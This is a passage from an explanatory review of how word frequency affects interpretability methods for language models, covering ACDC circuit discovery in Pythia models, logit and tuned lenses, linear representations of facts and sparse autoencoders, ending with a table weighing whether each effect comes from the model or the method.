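Jacovi and colleagues also found that one word's score can change how important readers think the next word is. If "New" has a strong colour, for instance, readers may think "York" is more important than its own colour suggests. With random scores, this happened when the word on the left belonged to the same phrase. When the neighbour was not part of the same phrase, a strong colour on it made the word seem less important.

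With SHAP scores, neighbouring words in the same phrase still affected ratings, but the effect came from the word on the right. The researchers identified phrases using both grammatical structure and how strongly two words tend to occur together in Wikipedia. A common word such as "New" may therefore get different ratings in "New York" and in a less familiar combination, even if its score and frequency stay the same.

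## Do other interpretability methods give different results for rare words?

Several methods for studying a model's internal workings give different results for common and rare words. Sometimes the model processes rare words differently, but in other cases most of the difference comes from the method.

### Circuits for common and rare tokens

A circuit is a part of a model's network that is enough to produce most of the model's performance on a task. The network is made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, connected by edges that carry one component's output to another. Researchers look for circuits by removing edges that aren't needed for the task.

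The ACDC algorithm automates this search. It runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the information the task requires. It then goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal from the normal run with its signal from the corrupted run. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC removes the edge, and the edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

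*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to test whether models have different circuits for common and rare tokens. Its task was a shorter version of Niu and colleagues' copying task, with five random tokens before the target instead of ten. The corrupted prompts replace the second appearance of those five tokens with other random tokens, which removes the cue for copying the target.

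The researchers made four sets of prompts, each using tokens from a single frequency band, based on counts in the Pile. Each band covered about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies, or about 150 to 1 across all four. The researchers used only lowercase whole words and matched their lengths across bands. A fifth set drew on all four bands, with common tokens appearing more often. They ran ACDC three times on each set for each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using new tokens each time, which produced 75 circuits.

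Most of the variation between circuits came from running ACDC again with new tokens, not from changing the frequency band. Circuits from the same band had only slightly more edges in common than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average if they came from the same band and 36.6% if they came from different bands. Circuits for rarer tokens were also larger in all but the smallest model. In Pythia-1.4B, they contained 3.2% of the model's edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common.

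#### Testing what the edges do

Makou and colleagues tested whether different edges could still do the same job. They started with the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five sets of prompts, then added the edges that appeared for only one set. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that set and by 73.3 points on the other sets. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by about 1 point. If the extra edges did something specific to rare tokens, they would have helped much less with common ones. Across the five models, the gain on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the gain on the set the edges came from.

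The edges common to all five sets were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But adding the edges that appeared for at least three sets closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

The researchers also took a model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserted it into another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. This rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

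Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization". They argue that a model often has several routes for the same computation. If either of two edges is enough to pass on the target token, ACDC can remove one without harm, but the other then becomes essential. A small difference between prompts may decide which edge stays, so the two circuits look different even though the model works the same way.

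The circuits for rare and common tokens still differ. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts from the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were right on only 71.7% of the rarer prompts. The researchers attribute this gap to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That does not explain why ACDC keeps more edges for rarer tokens. The model may need more of the same components to copy rarer tokens reliably.

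The extra edges also helped slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed signals with zeros, but the larger models then hardly worked. When they used average signals instead, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, although it grew to about 5 to 7 points in the three largest models. The study is therefore good evidence against separate circuits for rare and common tokens, but it does not rule out modest differences.

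#### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Whether a circuit seems to work depends on how researchers test it. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from attention head A to head B, but not the edge from A to C. In an edge-level evaluation, B gets A's normal signal and C gets the corrupted one. In a source-level evaluation, both get the normal signal, because at least one of A's edges is in the circuit.

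A circuit's source-level accuracy therefore depends partly on edges the circuit does not contain. When Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five sets, accuracy was higher at source level than at edge level by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B and 22 points in Pythia-70M. With only a source-level test, the common edges would have appeared almost sufficient by themselves. Source-level evaluation also cannot distinguish two circuits whose edges start from the same components but end in different places.

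#### Would the tests detect a real difference?

Makou and colleagues checked whether the tests could detect separate mechanisms, because otherwise a failure to find them would mean little. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the earlier tokens and give an answer it had memorised in training.

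Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads harmed copying but not memory, while disabling feed-forward blocks harmed memory but not copying. This confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The researchers ran the same circuit tests on those six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

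The tests can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms. Rare tokens are a harder case, because a model's handling of them might differ only partly from its handling of common ones.

#### Subject–verb agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on a grammar task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "the keys near the cabinet". Both nouns came from the same frequency band. Again, most of the gain from edges specific to one band (94% to 99%) carried over to the other bands. Edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

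However, rarer nouns did not consistently produce larger circuits, so the size difference in the copying task may be specific to that task. In four of the five models, circuits from the more common bands also transferred better to rarer nouns than circuits from the rarer bands did to more common nouns.

The verbs were always "is" or "are", which are very common. The results therefore do not show whether the circuit would also stay the same for rare verbs, on which BERT made more errors in Wei and colleagues' study.

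#### Limits of the circuit study

The copying test used fairly common words. The rarest band had only 97 suitable tokens, so the main analysis excluded it. All the models except Pythia-70M also copied tokens from every band with at least 92.9% accuracy, which left little difference in performance for the circuits to explain.

Makou and colleagues also note that ACDC keeps or removes an edge for every position in the prompt at once, so the test could miss a difference if common and rare tokens used the same edge at different positions. It could also miss differences within a component. The results cover only one family of models.

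### Reading predictions from inner layers

Makou and colleagues did find that models settle on rare tokens in later layers than common ones. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an inner layer, skipping the remaining layers. On the copying task, the prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rarer tokens and 61% to 72% for more common ones. The difference was about 6% of the model's depth in Pythia-70M and about 29% in Pythia-1.4B.

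The logit lens can mislead because an inner layer may represent information in a different form from the last layer. The tuned lens therefore adds a translation step. If **h***ₗ* is the vector at layer *l*, then

$$\text{TunedLens}(\mathbf{h}_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l\mathbf{h}_l + \mathbf{b}_l).$$

Researchers train the matrix *Aₗ* and the vector **b***ₗ* to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones. With this lens, rarer tokens still settled later in all five models. The delay is therefore probably a property of the models, though Makou and colleagues could not find its cause. Some doubt remains because common tokens dominate the lens's training, so it may translate rare tokens less well.

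#### Common tokens in early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the most probable next token at each layer. They divided each model's vocabulary into four groups by frequency in Wikipedia, not in the models' training data.

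| Tokens in the group | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 10 most common | 23–25% |
| Next 90 | 16–20% |
| Next 900 | 16–21% |
| All others | 35–40% |

At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Around 80% of the first layer's predictions from that group had changed by the last layer. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models' initial predictions are based on token frequency and that later layers refine them using more context.

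#### Does the model make the guess, or does the lens?

The plain logit lens gives the opposite result, with tokens from the rarest group dominating its predictions in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues argue that the lens fails to decode those layers. A nearly random prediction would usually fall in the rarest group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens.

That explanation is reasonable, but the tuned lens has its own way of producing the pattern. Suppose an early layer contains no information about the next token. The lens can then do no better than give the same probabilities *q* every time. If *p* is the model's final probability for a token, the values that best match it across many passages are the averages:

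$$q(v) = \mathbb{E}[p(v)].$$

These averages roughly follow token frequency. If "the" had the highest average, at 5%, it would be the lens's top prediction for every passage, even though the layer contained no guess.

Gupta and colleagues checked for such a bias in the lens and found that the average probability it gives each token closely matches the average in the last layer. But a lens that always gave these averages, whatever the layer contained, would match exactly. They also point out that common tokens dominate only in early layers, although the training method is the same for every layer. We would expect this under either explanation, since later layers give the lens more information.

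Their best evidence comes from retraining the lens on Pythia-6.9B while reducing the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, which suggests that the lens did not simply learn to favour it. However, the test covered only one token, and the lens still uses the model's own prediction head, which may favour common tokens, as GPT-2's does.

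These results show that early layers usually contain too little information for the lens to identify a rare next word. It is less clear whether those layers actively promote common words. Researchers could test this by replacing an early layer's vectors with their average, which contains no information about the particular passage. If the lens still gave mostly the same top predictions, the layer could not be the source of those predictions.

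### Linear representations of facts

Some facts seem to have a simple form inside a model. If the model represents "capital of" linearly, a single formula can turn its vector for any country into the vector from which it predicts the capital:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Here **s** is the subject's vector in a middle layer and **o** is the vector in the last layer. Researchers can also use such formulas to change what a model says. Merullo and colleagues tested whether the formulas work better for facts that appear more often in training.

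They examined 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. They calculated *W* and **b** for each kind by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples. They tested each formula by using it to edit a subject's vector and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended. For example, a successful edit to the vector for Miles Davis would make the model name the guitar as his instrument instead of the trumpet.

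The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for the count of subjects alone and 0.59 for the count of answers alone. Once a kind of fact passed a certain average number of co-occurrences, more than 90% of edits typically worked.

| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
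| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, the threshold held both early and late in training. Kinds of facts that had reached it by 41 billion tokens usually already had a good linear formula, so the amount of training alone does not explain the result. The smaller model needed more examples, but three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size.

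These are averages for a whole kind of fact, so they do not mean that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn that Paris is the capital of France. Some kinds of fact below the threshold also had good linear formulas. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain the models with different counts, so other differences between kinds of fact could explain part of the correlation.

Models can also know rare facts that do not fit a linear formula. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included solved examples, but only 44% of edits worked. A researcher who took the lack of a linear formula as a lack of knowledge would underestimate what the model knows about stars.

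#### Predicting training frequency

If linear formulas work better for common facts, their quality should help predict how often terms occur in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues tested this by training a statistical model to make that prediction. They fitted it on either OLMo-7B or GPT-J and tested it on the other language model, using kinds of fact it had not seen.

The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count. "Answer" is the count of the answer alone, and "pair" is the number of times the subject and answer occur together.

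| Basis for the prediction | Answer, OLMo to GPT-J | Answer, GPT-J to OLMo | Pair, OLMo to GPT-J | Pair, GPT-J to OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the linear formulas | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Model's probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always the average frequency | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The quality of the formulas clearly helped predict how often answers occur in GPT-J's training data. In the other three columns, its advantage over at least one simpler method was small compared with the variation between runs.

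Individual predictions could also be far off. The statistical model estimated that "Princess Diana" occurred 5,826 times based on the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 times based on the same fact about Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. The method is too imprecise to count words in a private training set, but it shows that the linearity of a representation partly reflects frequency.

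### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one clear meaning. Training makes the sum as close as possible to the original vector while keeping the number of active features low. The training vectors come from ordinary text, so common tokens influence the features more than rare ones do, much as they do when the language model itself is trained.

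Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) showed in *Tokenized SAEs* that a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones in all three layers they examined. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. Such features may reveal more about the training text than about how the model works.

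To free up features for other uses, they gave the autoencoder a table with one vector per token. If **a** is the model's vector for token *t* and **f**(**a**) gives the strengths of the features, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

The last term already accounts for the token, so the features only have to represent what the context adds. In one layer of the public autoencoders, 76% of features responded to at least one token on its own. With the table, fewer than 5% did, although the two percentages may be based on different cut-offs. The new autoencoders also needed about 25% fewer active features to reconstruct equally accurately.

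Dooms and Wilhelm then scored 20 features from each of several autoencoders, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. They gave scores from 1, for features that respond to single tokens, to 5, for features with a deep meaning. For one common type of autoencoder, adding the table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample was small, and the scores were subjective.

The language model stayed the same, so the change in features must come from the autoencoder. But the model also plays a part. Dooms and Wilhelm found that GPT-2's vectors can often be approximated from the last three tokens alone, so much of the information in them is about individual tokens and their neighbours.

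#### Which tokens get their own feature?

In GPT-2 Small, moderately common tokens had more sparse autoencoder features of their own than expected, while very common and very rare tokens had fewer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that respond almost entirely to one word and its variants. Of these features, 66.5% were for tokens between the 1,000th and 10,000th most common, compared with a baseline of 26.7%. Very rare tokens may occur too seldom to be worth a feature, while a word such as "the" may activate different features in different contexts.

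Cho and colleagues also removed features from six models and measured how much the score of the corresponding token fell. The average drop was 0.22 for function words, such as "the". Ordinary nouns and numbers are both rarer than function words, but the average drop was 0.06 for nouns and 0.52 for numbers, so the type of word seems to matter as well as its frequency.

The number of single-word features depends heavily on the method. By one measure, such features were 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. But the two models' autoencoders came from different families, and converting the Llama autoencoders to another format had changed the activation values this measure uses. By a second measure, based on each feature's direction, autoencoders from the Llama family had 2,872 single-word features. Researchers could therefore mistake a difference between autoencoders, or between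 ways of counting features, for a difference in how two models treat common and rare words.

### Is it the model, the method or both?

If a frequency effect disappears when researchers analyse the same model with another method, it probably comes from the original method. If it persists, or if it matches a difference in what the model can do, it more likely comes from the model.

| Effect of frequency | Likely source | Main evidence |
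|---|---|---|
| Rarer tokens have different circuits | Mostly the method | Edges found for one band help almost as much on the others |
| Models settle on rarer tokens later | Probably the model | Both lenses show the delay |
| Common tokens dominate early predictions | Unclear | The two lenses give opposite results |
| Linear formulas work better for common facts | Both | Edits succeed more often for common facts, but models also know rare facts that the formulas miss |
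| Many autoencoder features stand for common tokens | Both, with a large part from the method | A table of token vectors removes most of these features, but the model's vectors do contain information about individual tokens |

When different results for rare words come from both the model and the method, frequency has changed the model in a way that makes the method less reliable for those words. Cosine similarity is another example, because it mixes differences in frequency with differences in meaning.
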